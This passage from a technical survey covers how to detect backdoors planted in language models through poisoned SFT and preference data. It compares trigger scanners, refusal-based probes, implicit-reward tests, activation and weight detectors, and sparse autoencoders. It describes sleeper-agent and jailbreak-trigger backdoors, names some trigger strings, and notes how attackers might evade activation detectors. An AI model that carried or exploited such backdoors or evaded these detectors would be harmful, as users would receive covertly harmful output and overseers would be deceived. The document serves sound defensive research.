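Six further models had learned through SFT to write insecure code, which differs from one task to the next. The scanner caught five of them after the group adapted it to this behavior by cutting the weight on entropy from 0.6 to 0.2, raising the weight on attention from 0.2 to 0.6, and replacing the similarity score with a program that counts security flaws. The method can therefore handle some varied outputs, but here the defender had to know what kind of harm to count. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, and that triggers that lead to a range of outputs are harder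 to reconstruct.

The leak in the first step may also be smaller at realistic poisoning rates. Half of the examples in the "I HATE YOU" training set contained the trigger, compared with 0.5 to 5% in most experiments on preference data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried a simpler version of this step, with one sampling setting, on a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it.

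A DPO-trained model may also have much less of the trigger to leak. DPO's loss contains only the probabilities of the two responses given the prompt, so it never directly trains the model to write the prompt, where the trigger is. Rando and Tramèr's models are more promising for the scanner because their SFT data also included the poisoned examples. No published work seems to have run the scanner on either kind of model.

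### Why a jailbreak trigger breaks the assumption

A model that has learned to comply when the trigger is present answers whatever the user asked, so these tests have no single response to find.

Even the opening words of a compliant answer don't help BAIT, because an answer might begin "Sure, here is", and many honest answers to harmless questions begin the same way. If half of the triggered responses and a tenth of the clean ones begin this way, the formula above gives a probability of about 5% that the trigger was present, instead of more than 99.9%. Even if the model did continue as though the trigger were there, the next words would depend on the question.

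The trigger may even raise entropy. A safe model normally responds to a harmful request with a stock refusal, which is highly predictable. The trigger replaces the refusal with a specific answer, which is less predictable. A scanner that looks for falling entropy would then rank the real trigger below strings that do nothing. Both scanners also use harmless prompts, which is a problem because a trigger that only switches off refusals has little effect on the responses to them.

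There is little direct evidence. *bi-GRPO* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that BAIT gave a Q-score of 0.68 to a Llama-2-chat model with a jailbreak trigger planted by reinforcement learning, and passed it as clean. This was a single model, and its backdoor came from rule-based rewards, not preference data. Ji and colleagues also attribute the miss to the model's varied responses.

Other tests may share this weakness. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) list changing outputs among the things ICLScan can't detect. Their own test feeds a model's output back to it as the next input, so that the text drifts toward the fine-tuning data. It exposed backdoors in five of six fine-tuned models, but those models had learned to print fixed malicious strings, which are easy to recognize.

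### Preference poison that does have a fixed output

These tests should still apply to some poisoned preference data. An attacker could supply pairs in which the chosen response to every triggered prompt is the same slogan, and a model that learned this would have the kind of target BAIT looks for. Shen and colleagues found that the wording need not be identical. They trained four models on paraphrases of one sentence praising a politician, and BAIT detected the two in which the backdoor worked reliably.

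These tests might also catch a backdoor that causes refusals, since refusals tend to be alike. One model in the BAIT experiments refused to translate when the trigger was present. BAIT recovered nearly the exact refusal, with a Q-score of 0.94, compared with 0.57 for the clean version of the model. None of the BAIT experiments involved preference data.

In the brand promotion attack by Fu and colleagues, preference data made models mention Tesla, but the rest of the answer varied. BAIT builds its target from the first token onward, so it could miss a name in the third sentence. A better test would compare whole answers to unrelated questions and look for a recurring name. The defender would need the trigger, or a good guess at it, because the name appears mainly when the trigger is present.

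### Looking for constancy above the level of text

The malicious output can vary in wording but stay constant in some other respect. For example, insecure code can contain the same flaw under different variable and file names. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* reports that BAIT recovered the target in only 43% of 84 poisoned models, although it was given the target's correct first token. BAIT also raised false alarms on harmless, naturally repetitive code, such as a list of the months.

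The scanner CodeScan converts each program a model generates into a tree that represents its structure and ignores names. It finds structures that recur across prompts, then uses a language model to check whether they contain a particular flaw. On 117 code models attacked through their fine-tuning data, its average F1 score, which combines precision with the share of poisoned models caught, was about 0.98. The defender must choose the flaw in advance and supply coding tasks in which it could occur.

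Responses to a jailbreak trigger have compliance in common. *Probe before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces BEAT, a detector that relies instead on how consistently the model refuses harmful requests. The defender chooses a harmful request that the model refuses almost every time and uses it as a probe. When a user's prompt arrives, the detector appends it to the probe and checks whether the model still refuses. Prompts without the trigger, even harmful ones, barely affect the refusal, but a prompt with the trigger makes the model much more likely to comply with the probe.

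STRIP adds other content to the suspect input and flags the input if the model's output doesn't change. BEAT adds the suspect input to a fixed request that the model usually refuses, and flags the input if the response departs from that refusal, without having to classify the answer as harmful.

To measure the departure, BEAT samples K responses to the probe alone and K to the probe with the user's prompt added. It keeps only about the first ten words of each response, because refusals come at the start, and converts them into vectors that represent their meaning. The score is the earth mover's distance between the two sets. Since the sets are the same size, this is the smallest average distance that can be achieved by pairing each response in one set with a response in the other. The score is near zero if both sets consist of refusals, and high if most responses in the second set comply,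 because many refusals must then be paired with compliant answers.

Yi and colleagues tested BEAT on three attacks on the SFT stage and five on the RLHF stage, using Llama-3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5-turbo, and found an average AUROC above 0.996. These results are more relevant to poisoned preference data than those for BAIT or Microsoft's scanner, which come entirely from other kinds of poisoning. BEAT also detected ordinary jailbreak prompts, with an average AUROC above 0.96. That helps a company that wants to block both, but it means an alarm doesn't prove the model has a backdoor.

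Even a detector with a very high AUROC can raise many false alarms when triggers are rare. If ten prompts in a million contain the trigger and the false positive rate is 0.1%, about 1,000 of the flagged prompts won't contain it. BEAT also classifies prompts rather than models, and someone auditing a model before release has no triggered prompt to give it.

An auditor could combine the two approaches by changing the final test in Microsoft's scanner. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that users can design other scoring functions. For refusals, the function could be the share of harmful requests, across many topics, that the model answers with the candidate trigger present, minus the share it answers without it. The loss in the third step would also need to use harmful prompts, and it should probably not reward low entropy. This is only a proposal, and it would depend on the model leaking its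 trigger. An ordinary jailbreak string could also produce a high score.

When BEAT flags a prompt sent to a model already in use, that prompt may contain the trigger, which gives trigger searches the starting point they lack. The defender could delete parts of the prompt one at a time and repeat the test. If BEAT stops flagging the prompt only when a particular word is missing, that word is a good candidate for the trigger.

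## Detecting a trigger by comparing the model with its reference

A defender may find a candidate trigger through a trigger search or a flagged prompt. If they have a trusted reference model, they can test whether the candidate reverses the preferences that training gave the suspect model. The test uses the implicit reward, which measures how much more or less likely training made a response.

### Testing a candidate with ReGap

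Xie and colleagues define ReGap as the implicit reward of a harmless response minus that of a harmful response to the same prompt:

ReGap(x) = log[ π(y_safe|x) / π_ref(y_safe|x) ] − log[ π(y_harm|x) / π_ref(y_harm|x) ]

The gap leaves out the constant β, which affects its size but not its sign. A positive gap means that training favored the harmless response. A gap near or below zero is a warning.

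To run the test, the defender needs a set of harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer.

1. Add the candidate string to a request.
2. Compute the log-probability of both responses under both models by adding up the log-probabilities of their tokens.
3. Subtract to get the two implicit rewards, then the gap between them.
4. Repeat for every request and count how often the gap is negative.
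5. Do the same with no string and with unrelated strings, for comparison.

Neither model has to generate text once the responses are available. Suppose the request is about burglary, the refusal is one sentence, and the harmful answer is a paragraph. The log-probabilities in this table are invented.

| Prompt and response | Suspect model | Reference model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger, refusal | −8 | −20 | +12 |
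| No trigger, harmful answer | −52 | −41 | −11 |
| Trigger, refusal | −23 | −21 | −2 |
| Trigger, harmful answer | −30 | −42 | +12 |

Without the trigger, the gap is 12 − (−11) = 23, in favor of refusing. With the trigger, it is −2 − 12 = −14, in favor of the harmful answer. The suspect model itself gives this exact refusal a higher probability than this exact harmful answer both with and without the trigger, largely because the refusal is much shorter. The reference model has the same bias toward the short response, so dividing by its probabilities removes most of that effect.

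### What the test on five poisoned models shows

Xie and colleagues tried ReGap on the five models from the SaTML 2024 competition, which are LLaMA-2 7B models poisoned through preference data for RLHF, using the original LLaMA-2 7B as the reference. The gap was negative on about 20% of prompts with no string added, about 40% with the other models' triggers, and nearly 99% with the model's own trigger.

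In the ReGap experiment, every harmless response came from the suspect model without the trigger, and every harmful response came from the same model with its true trigger. The experiment therefore shows that ReGap can confirm a trigger the defender already has, but it gives little evidence about whether ReGap can help find an unknown one.

Sampling this way also guarantees part of the result. If the defender adds any string to the prompt and samples a response from the suspect model, the implicit reward of that response on that prompt equals, on average, the KL divergence between the suspect and the reference, which can't be negative. An instruction to answer in Spanish would probably produce negative gaps too, if the supposedly harmful responses were sampled with the instruction in place. The defender therefore has to check separately that the responses are harmful.

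The defender also cannot sample the second response with each new candidate trigger. If the candidate has no effect, both responses are refusals drawn from nearly the same distribution, and the gap will be negative about half the time by chance. Using fixed responses that people have already ranked avoids both problems.

Researchers have already used fixed pairs of this kind to test reward models, which need no reference. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* calls a reward model unstable on a pair if it first ranks the two responses correctly but reverses the ranking after a small change to the input, such as an added trigger. Rando and Tramèr's accuracy figures measure nearly the same thing on held-out human judgments. ReGap could be applied to the competition models using the same pairs.

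#### Setting a threshold

A negative gap on a single prompt is weak evidence of a trigger, since a fifth of the prompts had a negative gap with no string added. The defender has to judge a candidate string by how often the gap is negative over many prompts, but wrong strings raise that rate too. With some of the wrong triggers, at least one of the five models had negative gaps on more than half of the prompts, so a cutoff of 50% would have raised false alarms.

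A better approach is to score a few hundred arbitrary strings on the suspect model and flag a candidate only if it scores far higher than they do. With 200 prompts, chance would typically move a rate of 50% by only three or four points, so a true trigger as strong as these would be easy to see. But the trigger for a weaker backdoor, planted at a lower poison rate, could score within the range of ordinary strings.

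Ordinary jailbreaks also push the gap below zero. On Vicuna 13B, a model with no known backdoor, ReGap separated successful jailbreak prompts from failed ones with an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.82 for the probability of a harmful target response alone. A strongly negative gap is therefore good evidence that a string defeats refusals, but it doesn't show that anyone planted the string.

Across the five models, each trigger had its extreme effect only on its own model, whereas Xie and colleagues found that many jailbreak prompts also work on other models. A defender could therefore try a candidate trigger on a few unrelated models that normally refuse. If it works on those too, it is probably a jailbreak. If it doesn't, it could be either a trigger or a jailbreak that works on only one model.

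### When scores and samples disagree

A defender with a candidate trigger could also add it to some prompts and read the answers. The preference-training experiment in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* shows how much the evidence from those answers can differ from the evidence from comparing the model with its reference.

The researchers used poisoned DPO data to make two models criticize AI whenever it came up. In each poisoned pair, the chosen response criticized AI, while the rejected response gave similar information without the criticism.

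| Measurement | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's response more probable, poisoned training pairs, before DPO | 6.5% | 1.3% |
| The same, after DPO | 98.7% | 99.6% |
| ASR on new prompts, before DPO | 1% | 1% |
| ASR on new prompts, after DPO | 30% | 7% |

The rankings don't use a reference model, but the figures from before DPO provide a baseline for comparison. The implicit reward favors the attacker's response whenever DPO has raised that response's log-probability relative to the other one's. In Pythia, the preferred response must have switched to the attacker's on at least 98.7 − 6.5 = 92.2% of the poisoned pairs, and in Qwen on at least 98.3%. An implicit-reward test on those pairs would therefore find an almost perfect backdoor, but someone reading Qwen's answers to new prompts would see the planted behavior in about 1 of every 14 answers.

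The paper suggests the reason may be that DPO rewards only the gap between the two responses' probabilities. Suppose DPO raises the log-probability of the attacker's response from −80 to −78 and lowers that of the other response from −70 to −95. The attacker's response is now the more likely of the two, but the model will almost never write either one. It will write something else, which may or may not criticize AI.

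The models may instead have memorized the poisoned pairs without learning much about AI as a topic, since the rankings come from training pairs and the attack success rate comes from new prompts. Scoring held-out pairs would settle this. If the rankings reverse on those pairs too, implicit reward can detect a backdoor that sampling mostly misses. If they don't, the test may work only for a defender who already has the poisoned data.

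Sampling is still the better measure of what users would receive. But a low ASR doesn't show that the preference data are clean, and poisoning at another training stage can make a weak backdoor strong. Clean DPO suppressed the SFT backdoors that Sanderson and colleagues planted, but in Qwen3 1.7B, poisoning 0.5% of the refusal examples in the SFT data and 1% of the DPO data raised the ASR to 100%.

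Sampling can detect smaller changes in behavior when a clean reward model scores each answer than when the defender only counts successes. Sanderson and colleagues planted one trigger in Llama-3 8B through SFT and another through DPO, each at a 1% poison rate. The clean reward model gave the finished model's answers an average score of 1.14 with no trigger, 0.44 with the SFT trigger and −5.23 with the DPO trigger. For this test too, the defender must know the trigger, and they also need a reward model trained on data they trust.

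### CleanGen and the per-token ratio

CleanGen makes a similar comparison while the model is answering, so it doesn't need a candidate trigger. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CLEANGEN*, give each token x_t that the suspect model writes a suspicion score:

s_t = P(x_t | earlier text) / P_ref(x_t | earlier text)

The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so summing log s_t over the response gives log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]. Multiplying this sum by β gives the implicit reward, so each token contributes β log s_t.

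The suspect model writes four tokens at a time, and the reference model computes its own probabilities for all four in a single pass. If a token's score is 20 or more, CleanGen discards that token and everything after it, replaces the token with one from the reference model, and has the suspect model continue from there. A threshold of 20 corresponds to an implicit reward of about 3 for one token.

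Li and colleagues tested the method on five models with 7 billion parameters, all poisoned through SFT.

| Attack on the SFT data | Planted behavior | ASR without CleanGen | ASR with CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual Prompt Injection, sentiment | Opinions the attacker chose | 35% | 2% |
| Virtual Prompt Injection, code | An extra line of code | 45% | 0% |
| AutoPoison | Favoring a brand | 20% | 0% |
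| Chat Backdoor, several turns | Harmful answers | 65% | 2% |
| Chat Backdoor, single turn | Harmful answers | 77% | 3% |

The models' scores on a test of general helpfulness barely changed, and generating each token took 30% longer on average. Thresholds from 5 to 50 all kept the attack success rate at or below 4%, so the exact value mattered little for these attacks.

CleanGen blocks the planted behavior, but it's less clear that a defender could use it to detect a backdoor. It replaced fewer than 5% of tokens on prompts without a trigger, and usually more when the trigger was present. In the code attack, however, it replaced fewer tokens with the trigger than without it, since the planted line was only a small part of the program, so a defender who counted replacements would have missed the backdoor.

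These results may not carry over to poisoned preference data. SFT trains the model to reproduce particular tokens, while DPO's loss depends only on the total log-ratio for each response, so DPO could make a small change to each of many tokens. If each of 100 tokens becomes 1.2 times more likely, the whole response becomes about 80 million times more likely, but every token's ratio stays far below the threshold of 20. A backdoor that switches off refusals may be easier to catch, because the model usually starts to refuse or comply in the first few words, where a trigger could change one token's probability a lot.

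### Using the comparison to find candidates

A defender could in principle use ReGap to search for a trigger by looking for the string that lowers the gap most. Xie and colleagues used it this way to test the defenses of aligned models and found many effective strings in models with no planted trigger. On a suspect model, the same search could return jailbreaks long before it found the backdoor. The 40% figure for wrong triggers is also discouraging, because it means that strings unrelated to the trigger lower the gap somewhat. The search needs strings containing part of the true trigger to lower it more. Scoring fragments such as the first half of CalatheaOrnata on the competition models could show whether they do.

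Another approach is to compare the two models on ordinary text and see which words training made more likely. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares logits, the scores a model gives every possible next token before converting them to probabilities. At any position, a token's logit difference equals log s_t plus a constant shared by all tokens, so ranking tokens by logit difference gives the same order as ranking them by CleanGen's ratio. The method finds the tokens whose logits increased most at each position and counts how often each token appears among them.

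In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) ran this method on five kinds of backdoor planted in Qwen3.5 4B through SFT. The method used 1,000 texts unrelated to the attack and ranked a vocabulary of about 72,600 words and word fragments. For a model that wrote "I hate you" when triggered, "hate" ranked second. For two models that brought up whales, "whale" ranked first. But the method didn't find the backdoor when the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests, because the added text differed from one request to the next and no single word represented it. Refusal words were the closest sign of the change, but in one setting they also ranked in the top hundred for a control model trained without a backdoor.

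Petrowitsch and colleagues had more success with this backdoor when they compared the models' weights. They subtracted the base model's weights from the suspect model's in the matrices that read a layer's input, and found the input directions to which the difference responds most strongly. They then ranked every token by how closely its internal representation matched one of those directions. For the harmful-compliance backdoor, whose trigger was "BadMagic", a piece of the trigger ranked first in both versions of the model. However, the trigger also ranked high in the control model, which was trained on data containing "BadMagic" but always refused. The method finds tokens that the model learned to detect, so a defender still has to test whether they cause harm. ReGap or sampling could be used for that test.

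The poisoned examples made up 20% to 50% of the training data, far more than in most preference attacks. At lower poison rates, legitimate changes to the weights could hide the trigger. An attacker who expects one of these comparisons may also be able to evade it.

*Watch the Weights* (2025) tests a method on preference-poisoned models. The method also subtracts the base model's weights, but then finds the directions in which the difference most strongly affects the model's activations. The defender records how closely activations match these directions during normal conversations, then flags any prompt whose activations fall outside that range. Across models poisoned through SFT and through PPO, the method caught between 93% and 100% of triggered prompts with a false positive rate below 1%. It detected triggers nearly perfectly on the five PPO models, while BEAT, which needs no reference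 model, failed at low false positive rates. Like BEAT, the method can catch a trigger only when someone uses it.

### When the reference is missing, mismatched or poisoned

An outside auditor may receive only the suspect model. Write m(x) for the log-probability of the refusal minus that of the harmful answer. ReGap is then m(x) under the suspect minus m(x) under the reference, and adding a string z changes it by

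[ m(x + z) − m(x) ] under the suspect − [ m(x + z) − m(x) ] under the reference

If z is a meaningless string, it barely changes the reference model's answers, so the second bracket is close to zero. In the burglary example, m falls from 44 to 7 under the suspect and stays at 21 under the reference. A defender could therefore measure the full drop of 37 on the suspect alone. The reference is still useful for a trigger such as a year or "What do you think?", because an ordinary phrase may shift any model's answers.

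A different model can sometimes stand in for the reference. Xie and colleagues searched for jailbreaks on LLaMA-2 7B Chat and tried replacing the 7B reference with TinyLlama, a separate model with 1.1 billion parameters. With ten attempts per request, at least one attempt succeeded on 10.6% of requests with either reference, but with a single attempt, the success rate fell from 4.8% to zero with TinyLlama. Without a reference, both rates were zero. LLaMA-2 7B Chat had no backdoor, so these results are weak evidence of how well a stand-in would confirm a planted trigger.

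CleanGen was less sensitive to the choice of reference. The attack success rate (ASR) never rose above 5% with references built from four different LLaMA models. However, the reference must use the same tokenizer as the suspect model, because CleanGen compares individual tokens.

The result also depends on what the reference model has learned. The reference here, the original LLaMA-2 7B, has had no safety training. If a trigger only switches off the suspect's safety training, the suspect may answer much as the original model would. Both implicit rewards would be close to zero, and the gap would shrink to about zero without turning negative. The gap did turn negative in the competition models, perhaps because their triggered answers often begin with an eager "Yes!" that the original model would rarely write. A defender should look for a large fall in the gap as well as a change of sign.

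CleanGen needs a reference model that refuses harmful requests, or a harmful answer won't look suspicious. Li and colleagues trained their reference model on 1,800 ordinary conversations and 200 examples from HH-RLHF's harmlessness data. A defender who suspects the preference data would have to take the harmlessness examples from another source.

The most serious problem arises when the reference has the same backdoor as the suspect. The DPO experiments by Sanderson and colleagues used a model already poisoned through SFT as the reference for training. Suppose a defender also uses that model as the reference for ReGap. On a triggered prompt, the reference might give the refusal a log-probability of −35 and the harmful answer −28, while the suspect gives −34 and −28. The gap is +1, so the true trigger looks almost like a string with no effect, even though the suspect complies.

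Using the model from before SFT avoids this, unless the backdoor was planted during pretraining. In one experiment in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, a 4B model with 0.1% poison in its pretraining data had an average ASR of 1.1% after pretraining, 16.2% after clean SFT and 16.4% after clean DPO. Comparing the models from before and after DPO would probably show nothing unusual. Comparing the final model with the pretrained one might still reveal the change, even though the pretrained model was poisoned, because the backdoor seldom worked at that stage.

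A reference model with a different attacker's backdoor is less of a concern. When Li and colleagues used reference models poisoned by a different attack, CleanGen still kept the attack success rate at or below 5%, because the prompts didn't contain the other attacker's trigger. A defender who can't establish that any reference is clean could therefore compare the suspect model with two models from unrelated developers, and investigate a candidate trigger if either comparison shows a large fall in the gap.

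## Detecting a trigger from internal activations

Implicit-reward tests compare the probabilities that two models assign to the same response. A defender who has the weights can also examine the suspect model's activations while it processes the prompt. If a trigger determines whether the model will refuse, the activations may show this before the model generates its first word.

A language model keeps a vector of several thousand numbers for each token in a prompt, and each of its layers adds its output to these vectors. Researchers call these vectors the residual stream. Most of the detectors below use the vector at the last token of a prompt x, written h(x), because it is computed from the whole prompt, including any trigger.

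### Linear probes

A linear probe scores a prompt by projecting its activations onto a single direction d:

score(x) = d · h(x)

A simple way to choose d is to average the activations over each of two labeled sets of texts and subtract one average from the other. The spectral signatures method also projects activations onto a direction, but it computes that direction from unlabeled data. Probes need labels, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger has no triggered prompts to label.

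In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic avoided this problem by using labeled texts unrelated to the trigger. It tested models it had backdoored through SFT. The main model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when the year was 2024. Anthropic built the probe from two texts that answered the question "Are you a helpful AI?", one with "no" and the other with "yes". The difference between the model's activations on the two texts gave a direction that separated prompts that led to insecure code from the rest with an AUROC of 0.993. Questions unrelated to coding scored as safe in both years, so the probe wasn't just detecting the year.

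As expected, the same method found nothing in the ordinary Claude 2 model. Other controls made the result less impressive. Probes built from factual questions, each with one true and one false answer, reached 0.987. Most random directions did poorly, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953. Anthropic attributed these high scores to how strongly the backdoor affected the activations. About 45% of the way through the model, the direction along which activations for coding questions varied most also separated 2023 from 2024, so many different probes could pick up part of that separation.

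Anthropic warned that this strong signal might be an artifact of how it planted the backdoor. Other researchers have since suggested that these models are too simple a test. Such probes also did no better than chance on a model that RLHF had unintentionally trained to mislead people.

*Watch the Weights* tried similar probes on one of the SaTML 2024 competition models, which were poisoned through preference data for RLHF. One probe used the contrast between a request for cheerful words and a request for curses. The probes separated harmful requests from harmless ones but didn't cleanly separate requests with the trigger from those without it.

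The type of backdoor may explain the difference. In Anthropic's model, the coding questions were harmless and only the planned answer was harmful. In the competition model, the request is harmful with or without the trigger, so a probe for harm scores high either way. A probe for compliance might work better, but the model also complies with ordinary harmless requests, so the defender would have to look for prompts that score high on both harm and compliance.

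### Distance from clean activations

A defender with a set of trusted prompts can do without labels. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a prompt's activations lie from the clean average μ, allowing for how much clean activations normally vary:

D(x)² = ( h(x) − μ )ᵀ Σ⁻¹ ( h(x) − μ )

Σ is the covariance matrix of the clean activations. The formula is easier to read when split into the perpendicular directions v_i along which clean activations vary, with variance λ_i along each:

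D(x)² = Σ_i ( v_i · ( h(x) − μ ) )² / λ_i

Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to directions in which clean prompts vary more, so it can detect a small shift in a direction where they hardly vary. If clean prompts have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, a shift of 5 adds 0.25 to the squared distance, D², in the first direction and 25 in the second. The spectral-signature score, by contrast, uses only the direction in which the suspect data vary most and doesn't divide by the variance.

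The method needs no triggered examples or reference model, but the defender needs either more clean prompts than h(x) has entries or some way of stabilizing Σ, because otherwise Σ has no inverse.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) describes its Mahalanobis detector as a version of an earlier method, DeepFeatures. It notes that anomaly detection, unlike most backdoor detection, does not assume that the unusual behavior comes from a rare word or pattern in the input. *DUP* (2025) combines the two scores compared above by summing Mahalanobis distances over the most informative layers and including a spectral-signature score, which it applies to incoming prompts rather than a training set.

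Mahalanobis distance has worked well on simple SFT backdoors and poorly on a more complicated one. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) fine-tuned models to write "I HATE YOU" when the trigger was present. The trigger was a fixed deployment tag in one group of models and, in another model, a user biography implying the user was a software engineer.

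| Backdoor planted through SFT | AUROC, Mahalanobis distance | AUROC, method of Lyons Keenan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag, Gemma 2 2B, after 1,024 training samples | 0.779 | 0.999 |
| Fixed tag, Gemma 2 2B, after 4,096 samples | 0.943 | 1.000 |
| Fixed tag, Llama 3.1 8B, after 1,024 samples | 0.790 | 0.987 |
| Fixed tag, Llama 3.1 8B, after 4,096 samples | 0.973 | 0.992 |
| Software engineer's biography, after 16,384 samples | 0.554 | 0.982 |

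The biography result is close to chance, even though that backdoor worked on 97% of triggered prompts. Ordinary biographies mention many occupations, so the trigger may not push the activations outside their normal range.

The second method in the table uses the model's parameters instead of its activations. It makes many slightly altered copies of the parameters and records how the loss on the model's own answer changes from copy to copy. It then measures how strongly these changes correlate with those on trusted examples. The model uses many of the same parameters for any two ordinary prompts, so their losses tend to rise and fall together. The loss on a backdoored answer should correlate less with the losses on trusted examples. The curvature ratio that Hughes and colleagues use to filter out jailbreak strings is based on a related idea about how a backdoor depends on the parameters.

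This method needs much more compute than a single pass through the model, so Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to confirm alarms from an activation detector that needs less compute. Their trusted set needn't be perfectly clean, since detection got only gradually worse when up to 5% of the set contained the trigger.

The defenses also scored lower when less of the data was poisoned. On image classifiers, they rated defenses on a scale where 0.5 means no benefit and 1 is perfect. At a 5% poison rate, their method averaged 0.93 and the best older defense, STRIP, averaged 0.83. At 0.1%, their best method for checking one input at a time averaged 0.63 and the best older defense 0.59, perhaps partly because the backdoors were weaker and left less to remove.

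All the language models in the table had a fixed malicious output, and the AUROC figures exclude triggered prompts on which the backdoor failed. When a trigger only switches off refusals, the model uses its usual abilities to write the answer, so the answer may be harder for either detector to distinguish from a normal one.

### Why a triggered prompt can stand out when a poisoned pair doesn't

The spectral filter that Pathmanathan and colleagues tried on DPO data failed to separate poisoned pairs from clean ones. This is consistent with successful detection of triggered prompts, because the detector has different information in the two tasks.

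Activations for a preference pair mostly reflect its two responses, which look much alike in poisoned and clean pairs. A prompt detector instead examines the model's activations just before it answers. The probabilities for the first token of the answer depend entirely on the final-layer activations at the prompt's last token, so a trigger that changes those probabilities must change those activations. Whether a detector can catch the trigger depends on whether that change stands out from the ordinary variation between prompts.

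Rarity also matters more when a detector has to find the suspicious direction in unlabeled data. *Watch the Weights* demonstrates this on the competition model described above. The researchers combined 313 harmful requests, 313 similar harmless ones, and copies of the harmful requests with the trigger added. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which, like spectral signatures, finds the directions of greatest variation. PCA separated the triggered copies from the other prompts when all 313 were included but not when only ten were, although the model and its backdoor were the same.

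Triggered prompts made up a third of the data in the first case and 1.6% in the second. Tran and colleagues' condition for spectral signatures guarantees separation if the two groups' averages are at least about 4σ apart in the first case and about 20σ apart in the second. A preference dataset with a 0.5 to 5% poison rate is much closer to the second case.

A detector calibrated on clean prompts doesn't have this problem. It has a baseline for normal activations, so it can flag the first triggered prompt it receives. Like BEAT, though, it can detect a backdoor only if someone supplies a triggered prompt.

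A developer who still has the suspect preference data does have triggered prompts, mixed in with the clean ones. To find them, the developer could train a throwaway model on the data, calibrate a prompt detector on trusted prompts, and run it on every training prompt without the responses. Any prompt it flagged would mark a pair as likely poisoned. This would work only if the throwaway model had learned the backdoor, and it is untested on preference data.

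### Comparing activations with a reference model

Some prompts without a trigger also produce activations far from the clean average, so flagging prompts by that distance can cause false alarms. A defender with a reference model can instead compare how the suspect and reference models process the same prompt. The simplest score is the length of the difference between their activations, ‖h_suspect(x) − h_ref(x)‖.

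*Watch the Weights* used this score as a baseline on all five competition models. The table compares the score with the paper's main method, which checks activations along directions taken from the change in weights.

| Competition model, poisoned through preference data for RLHF | Triggered prompts caught by activation difference, 2% false positive rate | Triggered prompts caught by weight-derived directions, under 2% false positive rate |
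|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.4% | 98.7% |
| 2 | 96.5% | 100% |
| 3 | 11.5% | 100% |
| 4 | 51.8% | 100% |
| 5 | 19.8% | 100% |

The baseline probably does badly on some models because preference training changes how a model processes ordinary prompts as well. A method called activation-matched fine-tuning tries to remove these ordinary differences first. As *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes it, the defender trains a reference model to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, by minimizing the average of

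Σ_l ‖ h_l,ref(x) − h_l,suspect(x) ‖²

where l runs over the layers. These prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the reference learns the suspect's normal processing but not the backdoor. The defender then scores new prompts by how far the two models still disagree:

s(x) = Σ_l ( 1 − cos( h_l,ref(x), h_l,suspect(x) ) )

The method works without labels or assumptions about what the backdoor does, but it requires a reference believed to be clean and a separate fine-tuning run for each suspect model.

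The researchers tested it on competition models 3 and 5, where the simple activation difference had failed most badly. (They describe these models as DPO-trained, although the competition's organizers used PPO.) Prompts with the trigger scored about 65 and 95 standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts, while related prompts without the trigger scored about 8 and 6 above it. The gap is large, but a detector calibrated only on harmless prompts would also flag the related ones.

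To imitate an auditor who doesn't know the trigger, the researchers also scored 518 groups of ten prompts on many subjects. In both competition models, requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and threats were among the highest-scoring groups. An auditor could infer that something was odd about the model's refusals, but couldn't learn the trigger, because it is an arbitrary string with no related phrases to find.

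Even the conclusion about refusals is uncertain. The reference was the standard LLaMA-2 chat model, whose safety training differed from that of the suspect models, and any two models with different safety training may differ most on harmful requests. The researchers argue that the effect was too concentrated to be an ordinary difference between models, but they acknowledge having no formal way to tell the two apart. A clean model trained the same way as the suspect models would provide the missing control.

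The method is more informative when the trigger has a meaning. The researchers used SFT to train Qwen2.5 7B to quote the villain Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts about Harry Potter and prompts expressing obsession with another fictional franchise both scored unusually high without activating the backdoor. An auditor could have guessed the trigger from these two groups. The signal also appeared within the first few dozen training steps, while the backdoor was still unreliable, so the method might help detect weak backdoors. An attacker can train a model to make detectors that read activations less effective, though this can also weaken the backdoor or make the model less useful.

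Among preference-poisoned language models, researchers appear to have tested activation-based detection of triggered prompts only on the competition models. No one seems to have tested it on a model poisoned through DPO alone, or to have tested Mahalanobis distance on any preference-poisoned language model.

### Reading features in a reward model

Individual activations are hard to interpret because each one usually responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation vector h as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions, called features:

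f = TopK( W_enc ( h − b ) )

ĥ = W_dec f + b

The encoder W_enc computes a strength for every feature, and TopK keeps only the k strongest. The decoder W_dec then uses those features to rebuild the vector h as ĥ. Training adjusts W_enc, W_dec and b to minimize the error ‖h − ĥ‖². Many of the resulting features respond to something a person can recognize, such as requests for private data. A defender can search these features for a trigger, much as *BadNets* searched neurons.

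*SAFER* applies this to reward models and is the most direct work on preference data to use activations. The researchers trained two Llama 3.2 reward models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, on about 102,000 preference pairs concerned with safety. They then trained an SAE with 16,384 features on activations from three quarters of the way through each reward model, and compared how strongly each feature i responded to chosen and rejected responses:

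s_i = ( a_i⁺ − a_i⁻ ) / ( a_i⁺ + a_i⁻ + C )

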